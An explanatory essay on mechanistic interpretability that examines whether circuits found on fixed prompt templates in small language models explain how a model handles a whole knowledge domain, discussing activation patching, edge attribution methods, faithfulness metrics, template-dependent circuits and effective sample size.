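# Whether circuits found on narrow prompt templates explain how a language model handles a whole knowledge domain

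## What a circuit is and what it would have to show about a domain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. One of its main subjects is the circuit, a subset of a model's parts and the connections between them that researchers think produce a particular behaviour. In a language model, that behaviour is usually choosing the next word in some kind of sentence. To find a circuit, researchers typically start from a template, a fixed sentence with slots, such as "The patient has [symptom], so the diagnosis is". They fill the slots to generate hundreds of prompts, run the model on them, and search for the parts that produce the right continuation.

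A circuit that accounts for the diagnoses a model gives in that one sentence frame may not account for how the model handles medicine as a whole. Medicine is a knowledge domain, a field with all its facts and all the question types and wordings people use to draw on them. Whether evidence from one frame can support a claim about the whole domain depends on what the methods measure.

### The transformer as a sum

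Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer updates that vector in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at its own position. Both updates are additions. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write them as

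$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP block. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for the idea. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's vector into one score for each word in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next word.

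Since the total is a sum, we can ask what each component, an attention head or an MLP block, added to it. Each component takes in the sum of everything that earlier components have added, so its output can travel to every later component. Each of these connections is called an edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with only 12 layers of 12 heads each. A circuit keeps some of these edges and drops the rest. However, later components respond to the total in non-linear ways, so removing one component's contribution can change several others.

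### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The search begins with two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. Hanna and colleagues give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", and "The key on the cabinet", where it should be "is". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted prompt. A common measure of the model's preference is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

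Activation patching then tests individual components. An activation is a component's output on a given prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by its stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

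Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which components are enough to restore an answer. Copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to show which components the model needs to keep the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with a small imaginary network in which component C depends on A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone is enough to restore the behaviour, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it.

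Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or its output on a corrupted prompt (resample ablation, the same operation as patching).

With these tools one can check a whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt. If $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ its score on corrupted prompts and $m$ the score of the circuit alone, then

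$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompts and −1 on the corrupted ones, and the circuit alone reaches 3. The circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, meaning it reproduces 80% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, whose logit difference was far larger than the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference.

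Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number found in either. If one circuit has 30 edges, another has 20, and 10 edges occur in both, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. This measure ignores how much each part matters. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a country from its capital with a circuit for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), and found a node overlap of 0.58. On the capitals task, the category circuit reached 0.61 of the faithfulness of the capitals circuit. In the other direction, the figure was only 0.2. A moderate overlap is therefore poor evidence that two tasks use the same mechanism.

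Patching 32,491 edges one by one is slow, and larger models have far more. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, estimates the scores of all edges together. An older method, edge attribution patching, multiplies two quantities for each edge: the difference between the sending component's corrupted and clean activations, and the gradient, meaning the rate at which the model's loss changes as the receiving component's input changes. (The loss can simply be the logit difference with its sign reversed.) A single backward pass through the network yields every gradient at once. The trouble is that the loss can be flat at the clean prompt, which gives an important edge a score near zero. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the clean and corrupted inputs:

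$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's clean and corrupted activations, $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the two inputs as token vectors, and $\partial z_v$ refers to the input of the receiving component. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) points out that the number of passes doesn't depend on the model's size. It searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and took this set as the circuit. The scores are still estimates. On one well-known task, the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores passed 0.8. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026)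 still uses EAP-IG to identify the edges behind a model's behaviour before editing the model's knowledge.

### The classic example

That well-known task is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main wrong candidate is "John". The team generated prompts by filling 15 templates from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

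Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into 7 classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads, which depend on previous token heads, detect the repetition by another route. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this signal on to name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name mover heads push the output away from "Mary", and backup name mover heads take over when ablation removes the regular ones. When everything else was mean-ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This percentage is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting a corrupted baseline as Hanna and colleagues later did.

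The researchers reported several gaps in what the circuit explained. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, knocking the same heads out of the circuit and the full model should affect both equally. The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something the model uses. The study also covered only attention heads. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task, and the researchers did not work out why. They also could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads, and they noted that GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models even then.

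In another experiment on wording, Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. They had predicted trouble because their circuit relies on detecting duplicate names, so the result supports the circuit. They added that their analysis did not cover how the heads behave on these sentences, since the templates contained nothing like them.

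The IOI study is now of historical interest as a detailed account of one task in one small model, which is all it was meant to be. In that task the model only has to select "Mary" from the prompt and copy it, whereas a diagnosis has to come from what the model learned in training. A circuit of attention heads that move names around therefore gives little guidance on how a model stores and retrieves facts about disease.

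### Four steps from a template to a domain

Suppose a team has found a circuit for the frame "The patient has [symptom], so the diagnosis is", with a faithfulness of 0.9. To get from there to a statement about how the model handles medicine, it would have to show four more things:

1. The circuit holds for other wordings of the same task, such as a direct question, a multiple-choice item or a paragraph of clinical notes.
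2. It holds for other tasks in the domain, such as drug interactions, anatomy or the reading of laboratory values.
3. Its parts serve this domain and not language use in general. Ablating them should damage medical answers more than answers about geography or grammar.
4. It carries most of the effect across that range, with little left to parts outside it.

A circuit can fail any one of these four requirements while meeting the other three. It might work for every medical task when the prompt is a sentence to complete, but fail when the same content is posed as a question. Another might link symptoms to diagnoses under any wording but play no part in drug interactions. A third might meet the requirements for wordings, tasks and share of the effect because it is the model's general machinery for looking up a property of a thing, as active for capitals as for diseases. The category circuit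 that did fairly well on capital cities suggests that such sharing happens. Finally, the same few medical components could recur in every wording and task yet account for only a third of the effect, with the rest spread thinly over hundreds of others.

The requirements also conflict. A larger circuit is more likely to work on new wordings and new tasks and to account for enough of the effect, but less likely to be specific. In the limiting case, the whole model meets the first three requirements perfectly but is not specific to anything. Hanna and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their category circuit, which was much larger than the others and, probably for that reason, moderately faithful on several unrelated tasks. High faithfulness across a domain therefore means little unless the circuit's size is also reported.

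### What a pair of prompts cancels out

The contrastive design itself makes it harder to generalize from a circuit to a whole domain. Suppose the clean prompt is "The patient has wheezing, so the diagnosis is", with the answer "asthma", and the corrupted prompt is "The patient has heartburn, so the diagnosis is", with the answer "reflux". One attention head responds to clinical language and adds 3 to the logits of both "asthma" and "reflux". Another adds 2 to the logit of "asthma" after "wheezing" and 2 to the logit of "reflux" after "heartburn".

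The first head contributes 3 − 3 = 0 to the logit difference. Its output is identical on the two prompts, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing, and the factor $z'_u - z_u$ in the EAP-IG formula is zero regardless of the gradient. The second head contributes +2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, so patching it shifts the difference by 4. The method will find the second head and miss the first, even though the first may be the reason the model names a disease at all. Everything the prompts have in common drops out of the score in this way, including the grammar, the cue that a diagnosis comes next, and the fact that both prompts are medical.

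The faithfulness test does not reveal that the first head is missing from the circuit. The test fills in everything outside the circuit with activations from the heartburn prompt, which is also medical, so the first head still contributes. A faithfulness of 0.9 therefore means that the circuit reproduces 90% of the difference between asthma and reflux. It does not measure how much of the model's medical processing the circuit contains.

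Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that tell Merkel from Biden but misses any that represent political leadership or the need for a country as the answer. They do not count this as a defect, because controlling for everything but one detail makes patching precise, and a researcher can choose the detail. Starting from "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can switch to the Louvre to locate the recall of the landmark, or switch to Italian to locate the handling of the language. But this limits the scope of patching results, which, they write, do not show how a model behaves outside the prompt distribution that produced them.

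Real circuits show the effect as well. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (" with "CKL", and corrupted the prompts in several ways. When the researchers replaced the word whose initial the model had to supply, four heads stood out, all in layers 8 to 11. When they replaced the words before it, two of those four appeared again, together with a head from layer 5 and a diffuse group of heads in the early layers. They combined the results into one circuit of 8 heads, and would have published a different circuit if they had used only one kind of corruption.

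No single contrast between prompts isolates a domain. A researcher could look for the medical part by contrasting a medical prompt with a non-medical one, such as a patient's wheeze with an engine's rattle. The clinical head would then get a score, but so would every component that responds to any other difference between patients and engines. The researcher would need further pairs to separate them.

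### What the choice of ablation decides

How researchers switch off the rest of the model matters as much as the prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in any such test, including whether to ablate components or edges, what value to substitute, and at which token positions. The seven earlier studies it reviews each differ from all the others in at least one of these choices.

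They then measured the IOI circuit again. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads outside the circuit and obtained 87%. Ablating edges instead, which fits a circuit defined by its edges, gave a median well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging produced substantially higher figures than dividing one average by the other. Scores also depended on which of the two names came first in the template. Zhang and Nanda had earlier found a similar sensitivity in factual recall. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching showed a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with random noise, but the peak was two to five times weaker when they swapped in another subject.

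Miller and colleagues found a principled reason for some of this variation in tiny transformers that implement a known program exactly. In one of them, a certain edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit the edge. Both results are correct because the circuit's task depends on the ablation. Once the researchers searched with the same ablation used to define the reference circuit, all three search algorithms they tried recovered that circuit perfectly.

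When the symptom prompts are tested with mean or resample ablation over other symptom prompts, the model is already set to give a diagnosis, and the circuit only has to pick one. With zero ablation, the circuit has to produce the medical setting too. That seems closer to testing a claim about medicine, but setting activations to zero can put a model in states that never occurred in training, as Rai and colleagues warn, and a circuit may fail for that reason alone. Scores for different templates are comparable only if they come from the same ablation.

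An average faithfulness score can also mislead, even when the procedure for measuring it is fixed. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A diagnosis circuit with a mean faithfulness of 0.9 could likewise overshoot on common diseases and fail on rare ones.

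## Experiments that find a separate circuit for each prompt template

Researchers usually average the edge scores over all their prompts before they pick a circuit. This gives prompts from different templates one shared circuit, even if the model processes them differently. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead searched for a circuit for each prompt and checked whether prompts with the same wording got similar circuits. They did this for three tasks in two small models. In their clearest case, the circuits for two groups of templates for the same task had almost no edges in common.

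### Scoring edges on a single prompt

A circuit for one prompt depends heavily on how well the method scores each edge, since there is no average to smooth out the errors. When EAP-IG averages the gradient, it gives every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt the same weight, even if the edge's activation hardly moves in one step and jumps in the next. Wu and colleagues replaced this with conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step:

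$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\,\big(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the measure of the model's preference, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of $K$ steps, and $a_e$ is the activation on edge $e$. In a hypothetical example, an edge's activation rises from 0 to 10 in two steps. It rises by 1 in the first, where the gradient is 1, and by 9 in the second, where the gradient is 0, so the edge changes the output by 1. CEAP scores it 1 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.

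Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true effect, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. They also drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each method to find a circuit for each set. The four CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the four EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

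### Two groups of templates in one task

The clearest result comes from subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a verb form that fits the subject. The dataset has 15 templates that call for a singular verb and 15 that call for a plural one, including "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts in different templates, scored the edges separately for each prompt, and built 1,000 circuits of equal target size. They chose the size at which average unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, fell below 0.2. They then computed the Jaccard overlap for every pair of circuits.

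In GPT-2 small, the templates split into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, although a linguist would say both groups test the same task.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task (IOI) and on greater-than, and ran all three tasks on Pythia-160M, an open model about the size of GPT-2 small. They conclude that circuits depend on the template in every case, but the evidence is less clear for the two added tasks. In greater-than, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should choose an ending above 45. The templates appear to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, so they are not rewordings of one another, and in both models their circuits vary gradually instead of forming separate groups. On IOI, the circuits in GPT-2 small never met the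 researchers' standard for the comparison. Their average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total.

An average like that is an unreliable standard for single prompts, though. Wu and colleagues describe one agreement prompt whose circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with only 31 edges, but around 80 after they added more. They traced such extreme values to the formula for unfaithfulness, which divides the circuit's error by the full model's gap between the clean and the corrupted prompt. An error of 0.2 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.2 if the gap is 1, but 20 if the gap is 0.01. Prompts with a small gap tended to have the worst scores, even though their unnormalized errors tended to be smaller. This probably explains some of the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found on individual IOI prompts. It also makes it hard to check whether a circuit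 for a single prompt is good, and the whole comparison depends on such circuits.

### A circuit borrowed from another prompt

Low overlap between circuits matters most if it predicts that a circuit will fail on another wording. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues test this on two agreement prompts. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" has 754. Their overlap is 0.126, or about 164 shared edges.

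On the "teachers" prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong one. With the circuit found on that prompt, the difference was 0.072. With the circuit from the "senators" prompt, it was −0.224, and Wu and colleagues conclude that this circuit pushed the model towards the wrong form.

That conclusion depends on the model's score on the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which the researchers do not report. Edges outside the circuit keep their corrupted activations, so a circuit that did nothing would leave the model at that score. The score is probably negative, because the corrupted prompt calls for the other verb form. If it is −0.3, the borrowed circuit moved the model slightly in the right direction. If it is −0.1, the circuit did push the wrong way. The intended direction is also unclear, because the researchers describe the intervention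 as favouring plural verbs, but by their own list of templates "The teachers the parent" calls for a singular one. The case shows that a circuit from one wording can fail on another, but it is weak evidence for the stronger claim that an intervention may backfire.

### How much of the difference is noise

Two circuits can differ because the model works differently on the two inputs or because the measurement is noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it changes when the sample changes. They first computed exact scores by patching every edge on every IOI prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. An edge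 that matters on one prompt may thus matter little on another, even when the template stays the same.

They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and changed the data in three ways. They made 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and the circuits found on these datasets had a mean overlap of 0.561. The mean was 0.790 with new datasets from the same source and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, so paraphrasing changed the circuits least. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but the February 2026 version gives that claim little support.

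The three averages do not cover the same cases. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small consisted of one edge, which gave a perfect overlap of 1.00 and raised the averages for bootstrap resampling and new datasets. Across the five combinations of model and task with figures for all three changes, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrap resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrasing. These are in the same order as the original averages but further apart.

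Resampling did much more damage than new data, which is odd because a new dataset is also a random sample. On IOI, for example, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under resampling but on only 15% with new datasets. The original datasets probably differed from the generated ones in some other respect, so comparing 0.43 with 0.80 does not cleanly separate the effect of sampling noise from the effect of wording.

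Another reason the two teams' results are compatible is that Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If each dataset contains a similar mix of wordings, the averages can agree closely even when every wording has its own circuit. In that case, changing the mix would change the average.

Other choices changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three of their 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors. As they varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5, the components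 identified as important in GPT-2 small changed. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

Many of these circuits are so small that changing one edge noticeably changes their overlap. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share six of eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75. Some circuits also reproduce the model's behavior poorly. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts in every setting, so their instability reflects problems with the method more than it reveals how the model works. Because edge scores vary so much within one dataset, a study of template effects has to compare the overlap between circuits from different templates with the overlap between circuits from the same template. Wu and colleagues make this comparison, and for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the difference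 is too large for this kind of noise to explain.

### The same heads with different inputs

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a method that uses no corrupted prompts and no averaging. They start from the attention heads that directly raise the correct answer's logit and investigate why each head attended where it did.

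A head decides how much the token at position $d$ attends to the token at position $s$ by computing a score from their two vectors, $x^d$ and $x^s$, and a fixed matrix $\Omega$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with weights $\sigma_k$, so that the score becomes a sum:

$$x^{d\top}\,\Omega\,x^s = \sum_k \big(x^{d\top} u_k\big)\,\sigma_k\,\big(v_k^{\top} x^s\big)$$

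Since the two vectors are sums, the score breaks down into many contributions, one for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. Franco and colleagues call each combination a candidate signal. Their method, ACC++, ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes them, starting with the largest effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The method then repeats the procedure on the attention heads that produced them. It gets all the activations it needs from a single forward pass.

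ACC++ uses no second prompt, so nothing cancels out. Its trace from the logit of "asthma" could therefore include the clinical-language head that patching misses in the invented asthma example. However, when the trace reaches a signal from an MLP block, it stops without identifying what caused the block to produce that signal. This may not matter much for name-copying, but factual recall depends heavily on MLP blocks, so a trace of a medical answer could stop at the point where the model recalls the medical knowledge.

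The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 3,000 IOI prompts, which combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names. In the ABBA order, the recipient comes first, as in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the BABA order, the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The researchers traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by overlap. They counted two edges as the same only if the edges also used the same direction.

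In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by name order, ABBA and BABA, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more, smaller groups that followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger open model from Google, they did not divide cleanly by name order or wording. The feature of a prompt that determines the circuit therefore differs from model to model, so a researcher cannot use the grouping in GPT-2 small to predict which wordings have similar circuits in Pythia-160M.

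Franco and colleagues also examined how the groups in GPT-2 small differ. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the name to the output, takes part in both. In the BABA example, it attends to "Kelly" because four earlier heads mark the name with a feature automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". That cannot work for ABBA, where the right name is the first item, so the head relies there on more general cues about repeated and parallel structure. Because a head can do the same job with different information, a fixed set of heads may be able to keep working on new wordings, as Nainani and colleagues found for IOI.

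The labels are only suggestive, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. In the researchers' test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that described them better than chance, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. If the trend continues in larger models, this kind of explanation will cover less and less of what they do.

The later version, listed for the ICML 2026 conference, adds IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, the languages used many of the same components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Related languages also had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the distance between circuits correlated with the distance between languages at 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry, and in Gemma-2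 2B at 0.80 and 0.84. These correlations come from only four languages, which form six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

Whether two prompts "use the same circuit" therefore depends on whether the comparison covers only the heads involved or also the signals that pass between them. A Spanish prompt and its English translation involve much the same heads, but they look different once the signals are included. Similarly, a claim that one circuit serves all of medicine could be true of the components but false of the signals. For anyone who wants to predict or change an answer, it matters more whether the claim holds for the signals.

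### What a faithful circuit can hide

A good faithfulness score across several templates doesn't rule out separate mechanisms, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks that it clearly handles differently, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. They then mixed the prompts half and half and searched for one circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, higher than the box circuit.

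The mixed circuit mostly combined edges from the two specialized circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both specialized circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. Each circuit in this comparison contained 5% of the model's edges. Pooling prompts on diagnosis, anatomy and drug interactions could similarly produce a faithful "medicine circuit" even if the model had no common mechanism for medicine.

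Rai, Geva and Yao next looked for separate mechanisms within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words in the slots, and searched for a circuit on 600 prompts of each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The box task supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Circuits transferred both ways in 3 of 21 pairs on IOI and in all 9 pairs on completing a repeated sequence, so wording clearly matters, but changing it does not always produce a new circuit.

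The overlap figures support the earlier warning that moderate overlap is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both. Two random sets of 5% of the edges would have an overlap of only about 0.03, so the circuits in the failed pairs shared far more than chance would produce and still couldn't replace each other. Near-zero overlap, such as Wu and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, is more informative.

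### Prompt families or no task circuit

None of these studies defends the assumption that each task has one circuit, but they disagree about what should replace it. Franco and colleagues instead explain prompt families, which are groups of prompts with similar circuits, and summarize each family by its most typical circuit. Wu and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. They argue that people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways, so if circuits depend on the phrasing, no finite search will produce a comprehensive circuit for the task. They also argue that nobody can be sure what an intervention on a known circuit will do when the model meets an unseen template. In the preprint's abstract, they write that finding a comprehensive circuit "may be challenging", but in the ICML 2026 abstract of the same paper, they call it "impossible".

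They reply to Franco and colleagues that moving from tasks to templates treats a defect in the models as a fact about the right level of description. A person can solve every IOI prompt the same way, by listing the names, dropping the repeated one and giving the other. In their view, a model that needs several procedures is redundant and less intelligent than one that has compressed them into one. They add that the families come from a post hoc heuristic, because researchers must trace the circuits before they can group the prompts and have no principled way to predict which family a new template will join.

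The variation that Franco and colleagues found is highly structured, with 30 combinations of wording and name order reducing to two groups in GPT-2 small. In the agreement experiment by Wu and colleagues, 30 templates also formed two groups. An endless supply of templates doesn't imply an endless supply of circuits, and the experiments don't justify the word "impossible". A count of circuits that keeps rising as researchers add more varied templates would support it, but neither team has published such a count.

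Wu and colleagues have the better case on prediction. Prompts group by name order in GPT-2 small but by wording in Pythia-160M, so even for a task as simple as IOI, nobody could have guessed the families from the text. Rai, Geva and Yao take a middle position. They first group prompts by their individual edge scores and then search for one circuit per group, which requires no task or template labels. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test on held-out prompts. This makes the heuristic more systematic, but it still requires running the model on a prompt before assigning it to a group.

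One of Wu and colleagues' suggestions brings the two camps closer together. They suggest defining a task as the set of samples that engage the same circuit, which is the same thing as a prompt family. For a knowledge domain, this definition would be circular. If "medicine" meant whatever prompts a given circuit handles, the circuit would explain medicine by definition, but a hospital would still not know whether its own questions were among those prompts.

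*Query Circuits* (2026) looks for a circuit for each individual question rather than each template, including questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on dozens of academic and professional subjects. On average, 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question. Finding a circuit for each question avoids the problem of averaging, but researchers would still have to compare the circuits to learn whether the model uses the same one for different questions.

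### Whether sparse models merge their circuits

If redundancy is a defect, a different kind of training might remove it. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, and found that the circuits for particular tasks became smaller. Wu and colleagues asked whether the circuits shrank because the model had merged its procedures for different templates. They tested two Python tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". Their circuits contained about 5.2% of the edges. The table gives the average overlap they measured between circuits for different templates of the same task.

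| Model | Quotation marks | else / elif |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary dense model | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer weights had more overlap between the circuits for different templates. But the circuits for the two different tasks also overlapped more, to a degree comparable with the circuits for different templates of the quotation task. This may be because a model with few weights has to use the same parts for everything. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the model has merged its procedures or runs separate ones on shared parts.

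The sparse model closest to the dense model in performance has 3.7 million non-zero weights. The dense model's circuits overlapped more than that model's on quotation marks and about equally on "else" and "elif". Forcing most activations to zero, as well as most weights, reduced the overlap further, to between 0.21 and 0.26 on quotation marks. These results don't suggest that sparse training, in its present form, gives a model one circuit per task. But the models are small and trained on code, and both tasks involve punctuation and syntax, so the results are weak evidence about how a sparse model would organize facts.

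### What a thousand prompts are worth

If prompts from the same template produce similar results, a large number of prompts is less evidence than it seems. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, and they correct for it with a simple formula. For $n$ prompts in equal groups of $m$ per template, with a correlation of $r$ between results from the same template, the effective number of independent prompts is

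$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}$$

Suppose a team tests a diagnosis circuit on 1,000 prompts, 250 from each of 4 templates, and the correlation between results from the same template is 0.5. The effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.5), or about 8, so the prompts provide about as much information on how well the circuit does across wordings as 8 independent prompts would.

Adding more prompts from the same templates would barely raise the effective number. As $m$ grows, it approaches but never exceeds the number of templates divided by $r$, here 4 / 0.5 = 8. At the same correlation, the 100,000 prompts that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates have an effective number of about 30. The 3,000 prompts of Franco and colleagues, which use 30 combinations of wording and name order, have an effective number of about 59, and 1,000 prompts spread over the same combinations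 would have had one of about 58. Spreading the 1,000 prompts used for the diagnosis circuit over 100 templates instead of 4 would raise the effective number from 8 to about 182.

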